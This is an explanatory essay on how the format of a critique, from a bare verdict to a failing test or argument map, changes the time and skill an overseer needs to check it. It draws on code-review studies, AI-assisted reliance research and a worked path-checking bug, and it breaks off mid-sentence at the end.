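# How the format of a critique changes the cost of checking it

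## What a critique is and what it takes to check one

A critique is one or more claims that a piece of work has a fault, along with any support the critic offers. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof or an answer from an AI system. The critic may be a colleague, a paid reviewer or another AI system. The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the critique, such as a journal editor who receives a referee's complaint about a manuscript, or a manager who hears from one engineer that another engineer's program is unsafe.

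A critic can present the same complaint as a single sentence, a page of reasoning, or a worked example of the failure. These critiques allege the same fault but differ in format, meaning how the critic presents the claim. Format affects the cost of checking a critique, which is the time and skill an overseer needs to decide whether it is right. This cost is highest for non-expert overseers, who could not reliably have found the fault alone.

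Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, write down a simple model of how this works. The probability that a person carries out a check correctly is at least

c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

where e is the effort the person spends, ξ their expertise and tools, and ℓ the cognitive load, meaning how much they must read and keep in mind. Neither f nor r ever falls as expertise rises, so an expert can bear a heavier load. The formula is an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues did not fit it to data from people. It does show where format comes in, which is mostly through ℓ.

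It also shows how a lighter check can beat a more thorough one. Suppose someone is checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication exposes any error, provided the person makes no mistakes. Under the loads that Zhang and colleagues assume, the person makes none about 94% of the time, so a wrong product could get through up to 6.2% of the time. For the same total effort, five small randomised checks lower that maximum to 3.3%, even though each one can miss a wrong product half the time. The advantage depends on the assumed loads. If full multiplication were half as demanding, its maximum would be 3.4%, which is under the 5% target in the example.

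An overseer can also skip the check and defer, which means accepting a critique because of who made it or how it sounds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) pairs over-reliance, which is accepting AI advice that is wrong, with under-reliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. Deference and over-reliance often occur together, but an overseer who defers to a critic who happens to be right has not over-relied, and the outcome doesn't reveal the deference. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that if an adviser is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, following the adviser is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out badly. This holds for advisers with a known record, but a new AI critic's record is usually in doubt.

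### Code review and the supervision of AI

Much of the evidence on critiques comes from code review. A programmer who wants to change a shared body of code submits the altered files with a short description, which many teams call a pull request. Reviewers comment on particular places in the changed code, the programmer answers or revises, and the reviewers eventually sign off. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed this process at Microsoft and surveyed 873 programmers there. Respondents rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding of the change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. A professional programmer reviewing unfamiliar code is, to some degree, a non-expert. Of the 570 review comments they classified, 14% concerned defects.

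AI developers have a related problem because they train models partly on human ratings. People score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well, so a rater who overlooks a fault rewards it. A critique, perhaps from another AI system, can help, but only if the rater can tell a good critique from a bad one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that paid raters may struggle to confirm obscure claims and to notice what a critique leaves out. Checking is harder still when there is more to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI write that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly oversee, and they count human verification among the costs of every comment their automated reviewer makes.

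### One objection in seven formats

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 participants, most of them students, a small task in the programming language Python. They had to write a function, a named piece of program that takes an input and returns a result. The input is a path, the written address of a file. The function should open the file, but only if it lies inside a folder called "/safedir". Of the 33 participants with an AI assistant, 12% wrote a secure version; of the 14 without one, 29% did. The assistant's code often looked only at the start of the path, roughly like this:

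```python
def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

The second line turns the input into a full address and removes steps such as "..", which means "go up one folder". The third line compares the start of the address with "/safedir", one character at a time, and the fourth refuses the request if they differ. A request for "/safedir2/x" passes because "/safedir2", though a different folder, begins with the same eight characters. McAleese and colleagues used the same task to illustrate the output of CriticGPT, an AI model they trained to write critiques that help human evaluators.

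The simplest critique is a bare verdict, such as "This function is not secure." To check it, the overseer has to redo the critic's work by reading every line and thinking up inputs the function might not handle safely. That takes a security reviewer's knowledge, so a non-expert can only decide whether to believe the critic.

Written as a paragraph, the objection might read:

> The function decides whether a file is inside /safedir by checking the first characters of its path. Another folder's path can start with the same characters, so a file there may pass, and someone who controls the path could read files that should be off limits.

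To follow the argument, the overseer must now find the line that the first sentence describes, confirm that it works as described, and check whether the conclusion follows. This requires only beginner's Python and a rough idea of how folders work. Someone who cannot match the sentences to the code has to rely on the critic's account of what the code does, and a mistaken paragraph can read just as smoothly as a correct one.

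When a critic quotes the faulty line and comments on it, the overseer doesn't have to search for it. The critic copies out `full_path.startswith("/safedir")` and writes below it: "This compares letters, not folders. A folder with a longer name can pass." The overseer reads one line and, if necessary, looks up what `startswith` does. But they have not checked the surrounding lines, one of which might already deal with the problem. Some faults also have no single line to quote, because a complex bug can be spread across many lines, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge.

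A critic who gives a counterexample writes only "Try /safedir2/x." The reader then has to check whether the function lets this address through and whether it should. The reader can check the first by running the function, or by comparing the two pieces of text once someone has explained the rule. Checking the second requires the task description and the knowledge that a slash separates folders, but no Python. A counterexample is one kind of witness, an object that shows the fault and that a person can check without understanding the whole work. It doesn't show why the fault arises or how many other addresses get through.

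A failing test packages the counterexample as a small program:

```python
def test_refuses_neighbour():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe("/safedir2/x")
```

The test runs in pytest, a common testing tool, and passes only if the function refuses the address. Running it takes the overseer seconds on a machine with the right set-up, and the result is "failed". A test that misspells the function's name would also fail, so somebody who can read a little Python still has to check that the test requires the right behaviour. The result applies only to the inputs used in the test.

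A suggested fix is replacement code that the author can apply directly:

```python
    if os.path.commonpath([full_path, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
```

To judge the fix, the overseer must know what `commonpath` does, apply the change, and try addresses inside and outside the folder. The Python documentation's *os.path* page helps by showing that, for "/usr/lib" and "/usr/local/lib", `commonpath` returns the shared folder "/usr", while an older function that works character by character returns "/usr/l", which may not be a folder. The page calls the older function "not secure" for finding a common path. The fix does not show that the original line was wrong, because the new code could work even if the old code did too.

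Finally, an argument map sets claims in boxes and draws lines to show which claims support or oppose which. In plain text:

```
The function can open files outside /safedir
 |
 +-- supported by (both needed):
 |      the check compares only opening characters
 |      another folder's name can begin the same way
 |
 +-- opposed by:
        no such folder exists on this machine
```

The overseer checks each box separately, then judges whether the two supporting claims together are enough. This requires much the same knowledge as checking the paragraph, but the claims can be checked separately, so a non-programmer could check the one about folder names without help and ask a colleague about the other. Each box is still an assertion, and the map doesn't show whether the critic left one out.

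### Four questions an overseer may have to settle

An overseer who confirms that "/safedir2/x" gets through knows that the fault exists, but before deciding what to do next may also have to settle whether it matters, whether the proposed fix works, and whether the critic missed anything. None of the seven formats makes it easier to find out what the critic missed, so the comparison below covers only the other three questions.

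| Format | Does the fault exist? | Does it matter? | Does the fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | As costly as before | As costly as before | No fix offered |
| Paragraph | Somewhat cheaper | Cheaper if the critic explains who could exploit it | No fix offered |
| Comment on the quoted line | Cheaper, with one line to read | As costly as before | No fix offered |
| Counterexample | Very cheap | As costly as before | Cheap to retry on one address |
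| Failing test | Very cheap once someone has read the test | As costly as before | Cheap to rerun on one address |
| Suggested fix | Slightly cheaper, since it shows where to look | As costly as before | A fix to try, without evidence that it works |
| Argument map | Somewhat cheaper, box by box | Cheaper if the map includes objections | No fix offered |

Importance depends on facts outside the function, so the string "/safedir2/x" would look equally convincing whether the fault was minor or serious. If only the function's owner ever runs it, and the neighbouring folder holds holiday photographs, the fault is real but hardly worth an afternoon's work. The same mistake is serious in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to files and tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known vulnerabilities,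 records that a matching prefix could give access to files outside the server's permitted folder, and rates the severity as high, at 7.3.

The file server also had a second hole. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), published the same day in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, concerns symlinks, which are entries in a folder that redirect to somewhere else on the disk. The "/safedir" function has this hole too: if "/safedir/link" redirects to a private file, an address inside the folder leads to a file outside it. CriticGPT's comment on this task mentioned both look-alike names and symlinks, then recommended `commonpath` "or a more robust method". `commonpath` alone stops only the look-alike names, because it compares addresses without following redirections; according to the Python documentation, `realpath` does follow them. An overseer could apply the `commonpath` fix, rerun the failing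 test, see it pass, and still have an insecure function.

Experts miss things too. The grading scheme that Perry and colleagues drew up for this task lists ".." and symlinks as the routes a secure answer must block, but not look-alike folders.

Checks of this sort are also one-sided. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws it. A person can quickly confirm the route by tracing the line, but if the line runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, a counterexample that works establishes the fault, but if it fails, some other input might still succeed. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit for their method in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. An answer may survive scrutiny because nobody produces a valid witness against it, and still be wrong.

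Confirming every point a critic raises doesn't help much either, because it doesn't test the parts the critic passed over. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check has at least a 1-in-J chance of exposing it, and repeated checks add up to real evidence. That guarantee depends on the random choice, whereas a critique directs the overseer to places the critic selected. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety.

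### Fast checking and fast acceptance

A second critique of the same function reads: "Try /safedir/../secret. The address begins with /safedir but leads out of it." This is a false alarm. The function's second line reduces the address to "/secret" before the comparison, so the function refuses it. Yet the critique looks as good as the true one about "/safedir2/x", and it may look better to someone who has heard of this kind of attack.

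An overseer who accepts both critiques within ten seconds without checking them is doing fast acceptance. One who runs both addresses just as quickly and accepts only the first is doing fast checking. Both take the same time, but the decision depends on whether the critique is right only in fast checking.

Overall accuracy also can't distinguish checking critiques from accepting them all. Suppose 80 of 100 critiques are right. Someone who accepts them all decides correctly 80 times. Someone who checks them, and correctly judges 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, also decides correctly 80 times (64 plus 16). Only separate scores for right and wrong critiques show the difference, because the first person scores 100% on right critiques and 0% on wrong ones, while the second scores 80% on both. A study that compares formats therefore needs to measure accuracy on right critiques,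 accuracy on wrong critiques, and time. If a new format saves time and both accuracies hold, people are checking faster, but if it saves time and accuracy on wrong critiques falls, they are accepting faster. A format could also make people quick to dismiss everything, which would raise accuracy on wrong critiques and lower it on right ones.

Many studies of AI advice have not reported their results this way. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because each included some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. A person may also have already held the same view as the AI, so most of the experiments asked people to decide once before seeing the advice and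 again afterwards. The equivalent for critiques is to have overseers judge the work before showing them the critique.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about marketplace listings, is a usable model for the record-keeping. It sorts every decision by whether the participant followed the AI and whether the AI was correct, and it logs the seconds spent on each page. It also holds participants on the page for at least 20 seconds, which is a reasonable way to discourage careless clicking. A study of fast acceptance would have to drop that minimum because it prevents the quickest acceptances.

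Scoring AI assistance separately on questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong can change the verdict on whether it helps. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 low-confidence questions with and without AI assistance. One kind of assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. People accepted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad to some extent but still accepted most of the wrong ones.

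## When a critique is worth checking: costs and benefits

Checking takes time even when a critique turns out to be wrong, so some critiques are not worth an overseer's attention. In December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues published the rule behind OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They want it to report findings that score highly on this measure:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of human verification
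        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is whatever the team avoids by learning about a real fault now, such as a repair after release. The cost of human verification is the time spent checking, and it isn't multiplied by a probability because the person spends that time whether or not the finding is right. The cost of a false alarm is any damage from a wrong finding beyond the checking time. Trębacz and colleagues don't list that damage, but it plausibly includes the interruption and some lost trust in the reviewer.

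The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a critique has a 60% chance of being right. Catching a real fault now saves 60 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes. The critic can write a paragraph that takes 15 minutes to check or supply a failing test that takes 2 minutes.

```
paragraph:     0.6 × 60 − 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 17
failing test:  0.6 × 60 −  2 − 0.4 × 10 = 30
```

The whole difference comes from the 13 minutes saved on checking. The critic would have to be correct about 79% of the time for the paragraph to be worth 30 minutes too.

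Setting the value to zero gives the break-even precision, the lowest probability of being right at which a finding is worth showing:

```
break-even = (verification + false alarm) / (saved + false alarm)
```

The break-even probability is 25/70, or about 0.36, for the paragraph and 12/70, or about 0.17, for the test. Reporting a suspicion that has a one-in-four chance of being right loses 7.5 minutes on average as a paragraph but gains 5.5 as a test. Less certain findings are therefore worth reporting in a format that takes less time to check.

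The result changes if the fault is trivial and catching it saves only 5 minutes. If the critic has a 60% chance of being right, checking the paragraph is now worth −16 minutes and checking the test −3. The test breaks even at a probability of 0.8. The paragraph would need an impossible 1.67, because checking it takes 15 minutes and saves only 5 even when the critic is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct comments on style. Their example is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

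### Why OpenAI puts precision before recall

A reviewer that reports more of its suspicions usually catches more of the real faults (higher recall), but a smaller share of its reports are right (lower precision). Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision because, they argue, people bypass a safety tool that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

With the invented numbers above, the reviewer doesn't need to be very cautious, because both break-even points are well below one half. Precision matters more if a false alarm does more harm than wasting a few minutes. It may, because a developer who switches the reviewer off also loses every correct finding it would have made later. If the harm equals 60 lost minutes instead of 10, the break-even point rises to about 0.63 for the paragraph and 0.52 for the test. The format also matters less, because quick checking doesn't restore lost trust.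 Trębacz and colleagues don't report measuring this harm. They call their balance an "opinionated guess" and let teams adjust it with their own instructions.

They set different priorities for the automated checks that score a model's code during training. They accept an over-sensitive checker there because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. Nobody has to read each finding, so the rule's cost of human verification is close to zero.

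The terms in the rule are hard to estimate. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) derived a similar rule for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Their break-even point also rises with the time it takes to verify a suggestion, but their best predictor of that time explained only 13% of its variation, hardly better than always guessing the median. So they predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion instead. In records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers, this would have let them hide a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected anyway. But acceptance is a risky substitute for correctness, because using it to choose which suggestions to show could lower their quality.

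Even experts find it hard to tell whether a critique is correct. Trębacz said in a talk that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to grade review comments, and that they struggled with code they didn't maintain. Trębacz also described dismissing comments at first, then finding after an hour's work that they were right. In the example above, a critique that takes an hour to check has no net benefit even if it is certain to be right, because it saves only an hour.

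Curl is a data-transfer program with billions of installations. According to Daniel Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each security report sent to its maintainers took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each to check, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. About 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Leaving other benefits and drawbacks aside, checking is worthwhile at that rate only if finding a genuine vulnerability saves an average of at least 30 to 240 hours.

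*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that the share of genuine reports had risen to 15 or 16% by April 2026. If checking had still taken as long, the requirement would have fallen to roughly 10 to 80 hours. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per issue and notes that better reports take longer to assess. That makes sense, because a maintainer can reject obvious nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim. Refusing to check the reports would save time, but in *ignore the slop* (2026) Stenberg argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

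The ease of reproducing a fault doesn't settle the "cost saved" by catching it. On 5 November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, with material for reproducing them and, in many cases, suggested patches. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service's own analysis rated 44 of them as low severity.

### When people accept critiques without checking

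OpenAI's rule counts the effort of verification against every finding, even though people often don't check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to difficult questions, some with links to sources. In 914 of the 1,232 cases with links (74%), the participant opened none of them. This is only weak evidence that people accept answers without checking, since a participant might have rejected the answer or spotted a problem without the links.

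A small extension of the rule shows what skipped checks could cost. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let d be the fraction of critiques that an overseer accepts unchecked, and let W be the cost of acting on a wrong one, such as the time spent making a needless change and later undoing it. Then:

```
value = (1 − d) × value when checked
        + d × [P(correct) × cost saved − P(incorrect) × W]
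```

Unchecked acceptance takes no checking time, and W replaces the cost of a false alarm. The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer and that people skip right and wrong critiques equally often. With the same numbers as before, it gives these values in minutes:

| Fraction accepted unchecked | Paragraph, W = 30 | Paragraph, W = 120 | Failing test, W = 30 | Failing test, W = 120 |
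|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| Half | 20.5 | 2.5 | 27 | 9 |
| All | 24 | −12 | 24 | −12 |

When a mistake costs 30 minutes, an overseer does better by accepting the paragraph than by spending 15 minutes on it. When a mistake costs 120, unchecked acceptance loses 12 minutes on average, and an overseer who cannot check would do better to ignore the critique altogether. In general, skipping the check pays when

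```
W < cost of a false alarm + cost of verification / P(incorrect)
```

That limit is 47.5 minutes for the paragraph and 15 minutes for the failing test. If the critic were right 90% of the time, the limits would rise to 160 and 30 minutes, respectively. So skipping the check is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, the critic is reliable, or the check is slow. Making the check faster means skipping it is reasonable in fewer situations.

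A critique's format can also change how often people check it. Suppose a more polished style raises the unchecked fraction from 0.5 to 0.8. With W at 120, the paragraph's value drops from 2.5 to −6.2, even though the critique is as accurate as before and takes no longer to verify.

*PA-User* (2026) similarly simulates a user who accepts, verifies or discards each item, whichever has the highest expected utility, and who always accepts when nothing is at stake. Some evidence suggests that real people weigh these things too. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against its benefit. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify AI output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they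 never do. A quarter described deciding by the likely consequences of an error. However, most failures to verify seemed to come from a lack of expertise. This is less reassuring than if people were choosing to save time, because a non-expert may be unable to check exactly when a mistake would be serious.

Checking less can be a sensible choice for the overseer and still make the final decision worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who receive AI advice and then choose how much more to investigate themselves, which takes effort. Even when they choose optimally, the advice can make their final decision worse, because they may save effort by finding out less. This matters when the overseer spends the time but a mistake would harm somebody else, such as the software's users.

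### Fok and Weld's argument about verification

If people skip checks because checking is expensive, a critic might hope to help by explaining more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests otherwise: according to this 2026 review, sources make verification cheaper, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. Fok and Weld had already built a general argument on this difference. It concerns a person who receives an AI's recommendation on a single case and makes the final decision, and it runs as follows:

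1. For the pair to do better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance, the person has to accept the AI's good answers and catch some of its bad ones.
2. That takes evidence about whether this particular answer is right. An account of how the AI reached it rarely provides such evidence, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason and a right answer for a bad one.
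3. An explanation does provide it when the person can use the explanation to verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take, as with a path drawn through a maze.
4. Most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. No explanation can confirm today whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, because the outcome also depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can observe.

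Fok and Weld conclude that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that explanations therefore seldom help.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 of those showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but participants who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores achieved it too, so the explanations may have added nothing. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes involved different tasks from most of the failures.

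In two of their examples, an AI highlights text to support its answer, but only one of the answers is easy to check. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence settles the question. Asked whether a film review is positive, the AI wrongly says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The quotations are accurate, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find that out.

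When a critique quotes a sentence from a report, a reader with a trusted source for the right date can confirm that the report gives the wrong one. The quote alone can't prove that the report is one-sided, since the other side might be on the next page.

Partial verification can be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save enough effort to help. For a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they predict that drawing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest path to all three would. However, a person could compare the lengths of the three paths and still not know whether a shorter route to one of the exits existed. The prediction holds only if the person trusts the AI to have drawn the shortest paths or searches for shorter ones, so in practice "allows verification" is a matter of degree.

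### Help without verification

Some explanations improve decisions even when nobody can verify the answer. In the simplest case, the AI is more accurate than the person. Explanations tend to make people follow advice, so they can raise the person's accuracy through deference alone. Fok and Weld accept this, but point out that such a pair does no better than the AI by itself.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) is harder to fit into their argument. In its experiment, 26 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession an online biography described. For some cases, they saw the AI's prediction and the two most similar people in its training data, with the AI's predictions and the correct answers for both. These examples don't verify anything about the new person. Copying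 the correct answer from the most similar example would have been right 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions. Yet with this help participants reached about 71% accuracy on both tasks, compared with 61% and 60% without the AI's help and 62.5% for the AI alone.

The examples helped partly by showing where the AI was unreliable. Participants often overruled it when it had been wrong about both similar people, and in this experiment it was always wrong about the new person in those cases. But the study was small and exploratory. Participants made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation, most had experience with machine learning, and the improvement on incomes fell just short of statistical significance.

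Fok and Weld cite this study and allow that an explanation can help by revealing a serious error, though they expect this to be rare. So it is too strong to say that explanations help "only so far as they let people verify". A more defensible claim is that an explanation helps when it gives people usable evidence about whether a particular answer is right. Verification is the strongest evidence, but a record of mistakes on similar cases also counts. An overseer who cannot check a critique might still benefit from seeing whether the critic's recent complaints of the same kind were correct.

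Explanations may also teach people to judge later cases better, which is the aim of *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Fok and Weld's argument covers only the decision at hand, so it does not rule out this benefit.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that helps explain why format matters. Suppose an ideal reasoner has all the facts of a case and the AI's prediction, and knows how such facts relate to the truth. An explanation computed from those facts and that prediction cannot improve this reasoner's decisions, because it contains nothing new. Similarly, someone who could instantly work out everything a program does would learn nothing from a counterexample. Explanations and counterexamples are useful because real people cannot reason this well.

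Guo and colleagues also recommend calculating, before any experiment, how much decisions could improve. In the example with the 60% critic, a perfect check that took no time and prevented all losses from false alarms would be worth 36 minutes per critique. If acting on a false alarm wastes 30 minutes, an overseer can already gain 24 by accepting every critique, so no format can add more than 12. If it wastes 120, the best policy without checking is to ignore every critique, which gains nothing, so a better format could add up to 36. A study in which false alarms waste little time could therefore find little difference between formats even if one of them made checking much easier. In *Verification-focused explanations*, design guidance based on Fok and Weld's idea, Microsoft also advises designers to test such explanations with a system's actual users, because measures against over-reliance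 can backfire.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

An overseer can be right to skip a check and still act on a wrong critique. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish two standards for when accepting advice is appropriate. Reliance is outcome-graded if it is judged by whether the advice turns out to be right, and strategy-graded if it is judged by whether the adviser could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew at the time.

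They prefer the strategy-graded standard, partly because the outcome-graded standard can assign opposite grades to identical decisions. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, the AI recommends approving both, and a bank officer accepts both recommendations. If the first borrower repays and the second defaults, the officer's reliance on the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second under the outcome-graded standard.

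The outcome-graded standard can also miss large differences in performance. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people always tell whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with its help, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance.

Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard compares expected performance, and it is natural to include the costs of checking and of mistakes in that comparison. In the earlier example, where the critique is wrong 40% of the time, accepting the paragraph unchecked is a good strategy if a mistake loses 30 minutes. It is a bad strategy if a mistake loses 120 minutes, even when the critique happens to be right. Applying this standard requires a good estimate of the critic's accuracy on the kind of work being critiqued, which is often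 missing for a new AI critic.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the outcome-graded definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, it looks as if the person should have followed the AI more, yet studies often trace most of the loss to people accepting its wrong answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues resolve this by separating two kinds of loss, which researchers can measure when they know the right answers. What they call reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

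Suppose that 60 of 100 critiques are correct and that an overseer has enough evidence to tell which. An overseer who accepts all 100 has only a reliance loss, because nobody who accepts every critique could do better. An overseer who accepts 60, of which only 40 are correct, has only a discrimination loss, because they accepted the ideal number but included 20 incorrect ones. The first overseer might become more selective just from being told how often the critic is wrong. The second needs help telling correct critiques from incorrect ones, which a format that makes checking easier could provide.

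## Which human review comments proved useful at software firms

Code-review systems record what reviewers wrote, which lines they pointed to and what the programmer changed afterwards. Researchers have used these records to study which comments programmers act on. The records cover a very large number of real critiques, but the reader of a comment has usually written the code, and programmers can act on a comment without confirming that it is right.

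### Microsoft's three-stage study

Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), began by interviewing seven Microsoft developers from four projects. They showed each developer 20 to 25 comments that colleagues had recently made on that developer's code. The developers rated 145 comments in total, explained their ratings, and found almost 69% at least somewhat useful.

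The developers valued comments that identified functional defects, which are faults in what a program does, or unusual cases in which the code might fail. Newcomers also appreciated advice about their team's tools and conventions. Developers often gave middling ratings to comments on layout, naming and documentation, because fixing these was not essential but made the code easier to maintain. They saw little use in false alarms, praise, questions that reviewers asked for their own understanding, or remarks about future work.

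The interviews also suggested a way to recognise useful comments automatically, since programmers had often responded to such comments by changing the code right beside them. For the second stage, the researchers labelled another 844 comments by hand and trained a decision tree, a program that classifies comments through a series of simple questions. The most important question was whether the code had changed within one line of the comment. The next was whether people had marked the discussion with a status such as "resolved" or "won't fix".

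In repeated tests on labelled comments, the tree found useful ones with 89% precision and 85% recall. The researchers also asked five developers to label 125 comments they had received. The developers considered 97 useful, and the tree identified 91 of those. The tree was good at recognising useful comments, but in this small sample it wrongly classified half of the useless ones (14 of 28) as useful.

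In the third stage, Bosu and colleagues ran the tree on 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects (Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio). It classified 65.5% of the comments as useful overall, and between 63% and 69% in each project.

When reviewers had never reviewed a file before, 32–37% of their comments on it were useful, compared with 65–71% when they had. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70–80%. New employees also improved during their first year. Bosu and colleagues suggest that people reviewing a file for the first time ask more questions and raise more false issues because they don't know the design.

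The share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. Developers said that large changes take more time and effort to review thoroughly, so reviewers may have skimmed those changes. Of the comments on ordinary source code, 70% were useful, compared with 53% of those on makefiles, which contain instructions for building a program.

### Comments that name the code

In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, Rahman, Roy and Kula (2017) looked more closely at wording. They collected 1,116 comments on particular lines of code from four commercial systems at one company. They labelled a comment useful if it triggered a change within ten lines of it in a later version. By this measure, 44.47% of the comments were not useful.

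Useful comments shared more vocabulary with the code than other comments did. The researchers scored each comment's similarity to the changed line it most resembled, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The median was 0.24 for useful comments and 0.17 for the others. Useful comments were also more likely to mention an element of the code, such as a function or variable (55% against 47%), but this difference was not statistically significant overall and reversed in one of the four systems. Code elements also made up a larger share of the words in useful comments, a small but statistically significant difference.

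One comment in their data, "Only check postable services?", led to no change. In another, the reviewer objected that the code called a function in two different ways, which was unnecessary because `market_id` was `None` by default. The programmer changed the next line.

The comment about `market_id` looks easier to check because it includes the value to look up and what the reader should find. To check the other comment, the reader must first work out which services the reviewer means and whether the question is a complaint at all. Both comments were attached to a line, so the reader knew roughly where to look, but a line can contain several things and the evidence may be elsewhere in the file. The reader can search the file for `market_id`, which wouldn't be possible if the reviewer had written only "that setting".

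But Rahman and colleagues did not measure checking, and the correlation could have other causes. For instance, a request to rename a variable has to name it and is also easy to carry out. Suppose that programmers act on 90% of trivial comments and 50% of serious ones, whether or not the comments name any code. If 80 out of 100 comments that name code are trivial, and 20 out of 100 that don't name code are, programmers will act on 82 of the first group (72 plus 10) and 58 of the second (18 plus 40). Naming the code would look as if it made comments much more useful, even though it has no effect in this invented example.

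Reviewers who understand the code well may be more likely both to use the right names and to be right. An experimenter could test whether the names themselves help by giving some readers an objection with the names and others the same objection without them, then measuring how quickly and accurately each group judges it.

The wording of a comment also poorly predicted whether it would trigger a change. A model that used five features of the wording was right 56.6% of the time, while guessing "useful" every time would have been right 55.5% of the time. A model that used only the reviewer's experience was right 65.4% of the time. Useful comments were no easier to read than the others by a standard readability score. They also did not contain significantly fewer questions, although the Microsoft developers had dismissed questions as unhelpful.

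### How developers graded different kinds of comment

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, asked developers for grades instead of relying only on what they changed. OpenDev is a large open-source community, formerly called OpenStack. The researchers sorted 2,500 comments from its Nova project by type, then surveyed 160 OpenDev developers. The developers rated 16 types of comment from short definitions. They also rated two real examples of each type, without seeing its name, as if they had written the code themselves. These are some of the average ratings, with both sets on a five-point scale:

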